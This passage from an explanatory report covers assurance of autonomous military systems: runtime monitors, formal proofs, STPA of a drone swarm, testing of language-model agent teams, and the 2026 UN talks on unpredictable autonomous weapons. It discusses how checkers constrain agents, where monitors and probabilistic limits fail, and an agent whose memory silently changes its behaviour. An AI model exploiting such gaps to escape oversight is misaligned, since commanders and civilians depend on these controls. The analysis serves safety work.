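The monitor is a simple case of runtime assurance. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes runtime assurance as a deterministic wrapper around the autonomous software that can intervene and bring the system to a fail-safe condition. The monitor repeatedly compares live measurements with a boundary between safe and unsafe states, and takes a fallback action when the system comes too close to that boundary. If this works, the limit holds whatever the policy does, so developers can try out a policy that nobody fully understands.

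The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it returned it as soon as the aircraft stopped, the policy might steer for the line again and the monitor would have to brake again. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) mentions hysteresis as a remedy for outputs that flip back and forth around a threshold. In the valley, this could mean returning control only once the aircraft is 150 metres from the line.

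The weakest assumption is usually that the monitor can detect the boundary. A line on a map is easy to detect, but many limits concern the operating envelope, the declared conditions in which people intend to use the system. If the camera is reliable only in light dust, the monitor needs a dust sensor and a tested threshold. Larwood and colleagues suggest a safety margin around the envelope, but warn that its edge can be hard to detect and that validating such envelopes is an open research question.

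The fallback action may also be unsafe. Stopping to wait for help was reasonable for a single Waymo car at a dark traffic signal, but caused trouble when hundreds of cars were in the area.

### Formal verification

Engineers can prove that the monitor works, as well as test it. Formal verification starts with a mathematical model of the system and a precise statement of the property to prove. In model checking, a program examines every state that a finite model can reach and either confirms the property or finds a case that violates it. For the two robots in the corridor, it would confirm that they never deadlock unless they start deadlocked. In theorem proving, a person uses software to help construct a proof, and that proof can also cover infinitely many states.

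The short proof for the monitor leaves out the position error. Let *v* now be the aircraft's highest possible ground speed and *x* its distance from the line. The monitor checks every *τ* seconds and lets the policy continue only if *x* − *vτ* is at least *v*²/(2*b*).

1. Suppose that at one check the aircraft has at least its braking distance left, so *x* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*).
2. If the monitor lets the policy continue, the aircraft covers at most *vτ* before the next check, so it still has its braking distance then.
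3. If the monitor brakes, the aircraft needs at most *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so it stops before crossing the line.

An aircraft that starts far enough away therefore never crosses. The proof assumes nothing about the policy, so it still holds after a policy update as long as the update can't alter the monitor. Similarly, the guidebook recommends separating safety-critical code from the rest so that changes to the other code need less testing.

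The proof assumes a maximum speed and a reliable deceleration. A stronger gust or ice on the rotors could make either figure wrong, and the theorem would then no longer apply to the real aircraft. The assumption most likely to fail is that the model matches the world. The Department of Defense warns that formal verification may not suit complex interactions with the physical world and can take too much computing for large systems. One monitor is much easier to verify than a whole swarm.

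### System-theoretic process analysis

A proof about each monitor doesn't show that the monitors are safe together. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents that can happen even when every part works. It treats safety as a control problem and has four steps, applied here to the valley swarm. There is now a line on each side of the valley, and the two lines are only 500 metres apart near the far end.

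The analysts first decide which losses and hazards they want to prevent. Here the loss is a crash, and the hazard is two aircraft coming closer together than is safe given their position errors.

They then draw the **control structure**, which shows who controls what, and with what information. The commander chooses the area and the number of aircraft. Each policy steers one aircraft and receives the positions of neighbouring aircraft by radio. Each monitor can stop its aircraft or steer it along the line, but receives only that aircraft's position and speed.

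**Unsafe control actions.** For every command in the drawing, the analysts ask how it could cause the hazard or another one. STPA has four categories, shown here for the monitor's override:

| Category | In the valley |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | An aircraft crosses the line |
| It gives the command when that is unsafe | An aircraft moves inwards where there is too little room |
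| It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The monitor brakes with too little distance left |
| It applies the command for too long or too short a time | An aircraft waits at the line until the whole swarm runs low on power |

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the designers work out how each unsafe action could happen. The second unsafe action can cause a collision. An aircraft inspecting a heat source flies a circle 40 metres wide, and each aircraft's position may be wrong by 5 metres, so the designers set the minimum spacing at 40 + 5 + 5 = 50 metres. Twelve aircraft side by side have eleven gaps, so they need 550 metres.

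Where the lines are 500 metres apart, the outer monitors keep their aircraft 5 metres inside them. That leaves 490 metres, or 44.5 metres between neighbours if the aircraft spread out evenly. One aircraft detects a decoy and circles towards its neighbour, which holds still as its rules require. The instruments show them 4.5 metres apart at their closest, but each aircraft's reading can be off by up to 5 metres, so they may collide.

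No component failed. The monitors kept the swarm inside the lines, the aircraft spread out as far as they could, and every position reading was within its stated error. But nobody on the ground had compared the width of the valley with the size of the swarm, and that check was the missing control. At most ten aircraft fit side by side, so the commander could send ten or have the swarm fly in two rows.

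The guidebook describes a case in which experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight test. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. One issue was that the manoeuvre for handing control from the software to a human might itself be unsafe. The case shows that STPA can find issues that earlier reviews missed, but not how many of the 50 would have led to an accident.

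STPA produces a list of scenarios and constraints without probabilities. The list depends on the analysts' skill, and above all on whether their diagram includes every controller that matters. If they had left out the monitors, they could not have found this collision.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case uses a proof, flight tests and a list of scenarios to argue that the swarm is ready for use, because they do not show this by themselves. Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into claims about the system, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. For the valley swarm, one claim might be that no aircraft crosses the line in winds of up to 10 metres per second. The evidence would include the proof and measurements of braking on the range. The argument has to show why the aircraft will brake as well over the valley as they did on the range.

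The Department of Defense advises developers to record possible "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and their answer to each. Ice on the rotors would be a defeater for this claim. CNA (2021) lists 565 questions about the risks of autonomous decisions, which can help in finding claims to make. Buyers can turn the questions into testable requirements, and commanders can use them as a checklist before an operation.

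In June 2026 the Department of Defense, by then renamed the Department of War, announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan military data and present options to commanders. It promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues question whether present methods can justify confidence in such systems. From the 240 test practices in their review, they identified eight assumptions about the system under test:

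- Three concern whether testers can specify its behaviour, inputs and connections in advance.
- Three concern whether its behaviour, the relevance of old evidence and its objective stay stable.
- One is that tests of the parts remain informative about the whole.
- One is that a person can supervise it effectively.

Agents that use language models weaken all eight, and Richard and colleagues conclude that the weakest part is the argument that test results will hold in the field. Suppose an agent keeps track of ships for successive teams of officers and stores its own guesses alongside real sightings, so that the guesses influence its later reports. The agent has changed somewhat since it passed its test, but its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new one.

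Richard and colleagues inferred these gaps, as they did the four pathways of failure described earlier, and did not demonstrate them in operational tests. They acknowledge that classified programmes or informal practice may already have closed some of these gaps. Their finding is therefore limited to what the public record can support and does not show that any particular system is unfit.

They propose ten narrower claims that an assurance case might still support. Four of them concern teams of agents and respond to those pathways:

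| Claim | What testers have to show | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Confidence in single agents carries over to the team, and any differences have a known size and cause | Run the same scenarios with the agents connected in different ways |
| Interfaces | Testers can observe and characterise the messages between agents | Distort messages and record how other agents react |
| Attribution and propagation | Testers can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread | Plant known errors at handovers and follow them |
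| Emergence | Testers can detect and characterise new capabilities or goals | Monitor changes in how the agents work together |

A tester could check how an error spreads through the planning team by changing the fuel delivery from day 3 to day 300 in one run and to day 5 in another. A checking agent would probably reject day 300. Day 5 looks plausible, and Richard and colleagues note that checks at handovers can miss wrong content that has the right form. Many of the methods they discuss come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. They leave the supervision of such systems to later research, so the ten claims don't establish that an officer could step in when the other safeguards fail.

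A checker can also limit a software agent at runtime by examining each action before the agent carries it out, and blocking any order to fire that lacks an officer's approval. But a commander's aim to "support the main attack" is too vague for a checker to enforce. Some proposed limits guarantee compliance only with a stated probability, so an agent may still break them occasionally.

### Staged fielding and evidence that expires

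Because some evidence can come only from service, Richard and colleagues argue that the decision to field a system has to be ongoing. The authority can start with a narrow use and widen it step by step. The guidebook compares this to human training, in which operators earn certificates one task at a time. The valley swarm might first fly over empty land, then over the valley with an officer watching every aircraft, and only later with less supervision.

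Monitoring in service then has to show whether the earlier evidence still applies. The directive clauses reprinted in the Department of Defense's guidebook require tests after changes to a weapon's software, and monitoring for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. These measures may not be enough for an agent with a memory, because its behaviour can change without a software update.

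Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as it was when it passed, and giving the copy and the fielded system the same sample of live inputs. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 8 per cent of inputs by chance. If the copy and the fielded system disagree on 9 per cent, there is little concern, but 25 per cent would suggest that accumulated memory has changed the system's behaviour. The comparison cannot show whether the change is an improvement. It can also miss a new enemy tactic, because both versions may fail in the same way.

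Evidence should therefore expire under set conditions, and a named person should be responsible for acting when it does. The braking measurements might expire when engineers fit new rotors, and the decoy tests when an opponent first uses a new kind of decoy. For planned changes, Richard and colleagues point to US rules for medical devices, which let a regulator approve a limited range of modifications in advance.

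They also recommend reopening the assurance case whenever a team's members or structure change. If the planning team gains a fourth subagent that arranges air cover, testing it alone is not enough, because the orchestrator has to reconcile four plans and the other subagents may rely on the new one. But retesting the whole team after every small change could be too slow, and nobody has yet established how large a change should require a full retest.

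A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive on autonomous weapons. Gallego asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding or shortened testing. With less testing before fielding, more of a system's behaviour would be discovered only in service.

### Learning at other people's risk

A system may still fail in service after a flawless series of test flights. Measuring that risk by monitoring the system in service exposes soldiers and civilians to it. Unlike patients in a drug trial, people living where the system is used cannot refuse to take part or withdraw.

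More test flights without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate, but only for the conditions on the test range.

The software could also run alongside human crews without controlling anything, so that engineers can compare its decisions with the crews'. This adds hardly any risk, but opponents and bystanders can't react to actions that the system never takes. Operating the system first over empty land shows some of the effects of real actions while endangering few people, but the safest places to start are often the least like a battlefield.

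Limits on area, numbers and ammunition can reduce the harm from each failure if the engineers foresaw that kind of harm. Supporters can add that existing methods also endanger people, so a delay leaves people at greater risk if the new system is safer. Judging whether it is safer requires a fair comparison with existing methods, which may not exist before the system enters service.

These replies are more convincing for unarmed reconnaissance aircraft than for weapons. A falling drone can kill someone, but a faulty weapon may kill many people before anyone learns that the evidence was wrong. In either case, the authority should decide before the first flight which failures would end the trial, because it will be under pressure to continue once commanders depend on the system.

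## Whether unpredictability should bar a weapon

An officer who orders an attack has to judge its consequences in advance. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, gives her three duties. She must direct the attack at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians (distinction). She must not attack if the civilian harm she expects is excessive compared with the military advantage she anticipates (proportionality). She must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing a weapon or time of attack that endangers fewer people. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law places this last duty on commanders in particular.

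These duties require a forecast, but not certainty. An officer who attacks a building she has good reason to think is empty has not necessarily broken the law if a family turns out to be inside. But she does need that good reason, and an autonomous weapon can make it harder to find. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

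### What the officer has to foresee

Suppose she sends an armed aircraft to destroy missile launchers somewhere in ten square kilometres of open country. It carries two missiles and flies out of radio contact. It attacks whatever matches its target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that it treats as a target. Whether the attack is foreseeable depends on what the law wants her to know:

| What she must foresee | Can she? |
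|---|---|
| Each target, with its place and time | No |
| The kind of object the aircraft will strike, and the kind of damage | Yes, if the profile rarely matches anything else |
| The limits of the attack in area, time and number of strikes | Yes, if the aircraft reliably obeys them |

Two lawyers could agree on every technical fact about this aircraft and still disagree about whether it is too unpredictable to use. The law requires attackers to direct each attack at a specific military objective. According to SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, lawyers disagree about whether a class of targets is specific enough when a weapon relies on target profiles.

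If the law required the person using a weapon to foresee each target, it would also rule out anti-vehicle mines, since nobody who lays one knows which vehicle will set it off. States regulate these mines rather than ban them, though most have banned anti-personnel mines.

However, foreseeing only the limits is not enough. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian developer of the "Terminator" drones, said of launching them into a selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." That outcome is highly predictable, but the attack is lawful only if the area contains nobody the law protects.

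Limits on area and time also help keep the officer's information up to date. Suppose her reconnaissance pictures show no civilians at eight o'clock, and that a civilian vehicle enters each ten square kilometres at random, about once every ten hours. If the aircraft searches ten square kilometres for 30 minutes, the chance that at least one vehicle arrives is 5 per cent. If it searches for six hours, the chance is 45 per cent, and over 50 square kilometres it is 95 per cent. The aircraft recognises launchers equally well in all three cases, but in the last one the officer's judgement that no civilians were there is almost certainly out of date before the attack ends.

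### The Red Cross's case for a ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons. Its position paper, ICRC (2026), starts from the existing rule against weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC considers this rule particularly relevant to weapons whose workings are opaque, for example because they use machine learning.

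In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also calls for two rules that don't depend on measuring predictability. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire them.

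The other rule would restrict the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because these stay military throughout the attack. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be an ordinary bus again by the time the missile arrives.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, links the case for a treaty to emergence. He argues that the law requires a system's choices to be fully predictable and explainable beforehand, which is impossible for learning systems because they exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. This overstates the law, which requires feasible precautions and a reasonable expectation of harm. His evidence for unforeseen behaviour is the hide-and-seek experiment, whose agents were still in training. A weapon whose software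 no longer learns would not invent tactics that way during a flight, although it could still use a strange tactic it had learned earlier.

His argument about accountability is stronger. War crimes prosecutors have to prove intent, and a commander whose weapon kills people unforeseeably, out of anyone's sight, is unlikely to face prosecution. Because a commander is harder to convict when she can foresee less, armies have little incentive to find out what their weapons might do. Others reply that whoever launches the weapon remains responsible for taking precautions, and so is at fault for launching it without knowing enough.

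According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia had been programmed by its operators to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The ICRC's rule would have forbidden the mission, because a petrol station is not military by nature. But the immediate cause seems to have been poor flying rather than a strange choice of target, and a remotely piloted drone can also hit a building.

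### Shells and soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that armies already accept a good deal of unpredictability. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 100 metres of where the crew aims. If the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, one shell in 16 lands more than 200 metres away, and one in 512 more than 300 metres away. Nobody can predict where the next shell will fall, but an officer can use these odds to decide whether a school 300 metres from the target makes the risk too great.

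The comparison shows that a weapon with a random element can be lawful if its users know how large the errors are, but not that users of an autonomous weapon know this. A shell's scatter depends little on what the enemy does, whereas an enemy who learns which features a target profile matches can add them to a lorry full of refugees, or make ordinary lorries resemble launchers.

Soldiers are unpredictable too. They panic, take revenge and misread radar screens. But a soldier, unlike a target profile, may notice a white flag that nobody told him to look for, and a court can punish him. Soldiers are also less likely than copies of one program to all make the same mistake at once.

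An unpredictable weapon may still cause less harm than the alternatives. Congressional Research Service (2022), which advises the US Congress, sets out the argument that automated targeting can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately, with less risk to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, the duty of precaution may favour using it. A ban that ignored the alternatives could lead an army to use a more familiar weapon, such as artillery, that kills more people. The argument needs evidence for each weapon and setting, though, because a weapon more accurate against tanks in a desert may not be more accurate in a town.

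*Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits how, when and where armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British weapons-law group Article 36, proposes attaching the rules to the target profile. States could then treat a profile for warships differently from one for people, even if the same software runs both.

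### What US policy requires

The United States holds that existing law applies to autonomous weapons and opposes committing to a binding treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy does not prohibit developing or using these weapons. The current version of Directive 3000.09, which governs them, dates from January 2023.

According to Scharre (2023), the directive's new wording requires measures that "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic surroundings "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, whereas the 2012 edition mentioned only time. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.

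The clause about adversaries requires more than technical predictability, so the valley swarm's flights over an empty range would not satisfy it. Testers still have to decide which countermeasures are realistic, and an opponent may choose one they had dismissed as impractical. The clause on stopping is weaker when the enemy jams the radio link, because an aircraft that cannot reach its operator has only one of the two options left.

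Scharre notes that "provide sufficient confidence" replaced "ensure", and calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since opponents adapt. But the clause sets no threshold for sufficient confidence, so two reviewers could read the same test report and reach opposite decisions.

The directive is under revision. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Gallego also asked what would protect commanders' ability to exercise human judgement over the use of force if the revision curtailed it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency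 Xinhua, the government had not published a new version by late September. The 2023 text was then still the latest public version.

### Geneva in 2026

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1980 whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In June 2026, UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) noted that beyond the general rules of international law, states had no agreement on which uses of lethal autonomous weapons to prohibit. A group of government experts had spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument. The wording on predictability changed along the way:

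| Text | Effects of an attack | Predictability of the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of December 2025 | Prohibits use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances | No separate requirement |
| Draft of July 2026 | Keeps this prohibition | Identifying, selecting and engaging targets must be adequately predictable and reliable |
| Final report, September 2026 | Restricts systems that cannot comply with the law | No reference to predictability or reliability |

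The December wording comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft. It also required states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A weapon was not to change its mission parameters significantly, for example by learning during the mission, without human intervention. The ICRC described the July draft and urged states to keep that draft's requirements.

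The final report contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The organisation says that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text by insisting on changes. Tan relays a Washington Post account of the changes, based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. On the last day, in a meeting closed to cameras and outside observers, the two countries made extensive cuts and removed a requirement that people review the targets an AI system had identified before a strike. Each had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

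Some of the deleted provisions resemble parts of the Pentagon's directive. The United States can revise that directive without other countries' agreement, which may explain why it accepts such wording there but resists it in an international text.

The deletion removed a requirement on the weapon itself, which developers and testers would have had to meet before anyone planned an attack. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text also dropped its references to design and development. The existing rules on indiscriminate attacks still apply, so the deletion did not make attacks with unforeseeable effects lawful. The losses Human Rights Watch lists do not include the prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit.

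Support for a treaty grew during the same period. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the experts' text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in favour of negotiating. Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Brazil and six other states formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

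The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from a treaty supporter's point of view. At about two in the morning, the screen showed a proposal to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, states had settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

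The experts now have until 2028 to develop this instrument and recommend its legal status. It could still become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", Anews reported, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. The conference president told reporters that the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. If predictability returns to the text, the experts will have to define it.

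### Measure, context and tolerance

Suppose tests of the launcher-hunting aircraft give these results:

| Measure | Open desert | Edge of a town |
|---|---|---|
| The officer correctly names the launcher it will strike | 20% | 20% |
| The object it strikes is a launcher | 99% | 92% |
| The strike falls inside the permitted area | 100% | 100% |

If a treaty barred weapons whose individual targets nobody can foresee, the aircraft would be unlawful in both places. If it required 95 per cent of strikes to hit launchers, the aircraft would be lawful only in the desert. If it required 90 per cent, the aircraft would be lawful in both. A treaty that barred "unpredictable" weapons without defining the word would let each state choose which outcomes must be predictable, in what setting, and what percentage is enough. A state that had already bought the aircraft would probably choose a standard the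 aircraft could meet.

Writing a single percentage into the treaty would not solve this, because some errors do more harm than others. A wrong strike in the desert may destroy an abandoned truck. If a wrong strike near the town kills ten civilians on average, an error rate of 8 per cent means an average of 0.8 civilian deaths per strike. Whether that is excessive also depends on the military advantage of destroying the launcher, which no treaty can specify in advance.

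Humanitarian law already uses terms without numerical thresholds, such as "excessive" and "feasible". Officers and courts can apply them because they are judging a particular attack with known facts. "Unpredictable" can work the same way if it describes a weapon's effects in stated circumstances, as the December draft's "anticipated and limited" does. Calling a weapon unpredictable in general gives them no such facts to assess. The draft wording still doesn't set a tolerance or specify what evidence would be enough.

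A treaty could require each state to specify the missing details for its own weapons. Before using the aircraft, its owner would have to record, for example, that in open desert, for up to 30 minutes, at most one strike in a hundred hits anything other than a launcher, even when the enemy uses the kinds of decoy the record lists. Supporting that claim at 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 independent strikes without an error, most of which would have to be simulated. The claim would no longer apply near a town, or once the enemy used a new kind of decoy.

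Even then, someone has to specify which system the claim covers. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, examines the definition in the September report, which covers weapons and components "operating together". Earlier drafts required functional integration, meaning that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change during a battle. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to determine beforehand which combination is the weapon. In that case, testers have no fixed system to run 300 times.

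The ICRC's rules on people and on objects that are military by nature avoid most of these difficulties. They might exclude some weapons that would do less harm than the alternatives, and enemy troops could protect themselves from the permitted weapons by leaving their vehicles. But the rules are easier to enforce. If an autonomous weapon attacks people in a field, investigators can establish what it struck, whereas to show that its owner should have foreseen the attack, they would need test records that the owner has strong reasons to keep secret.
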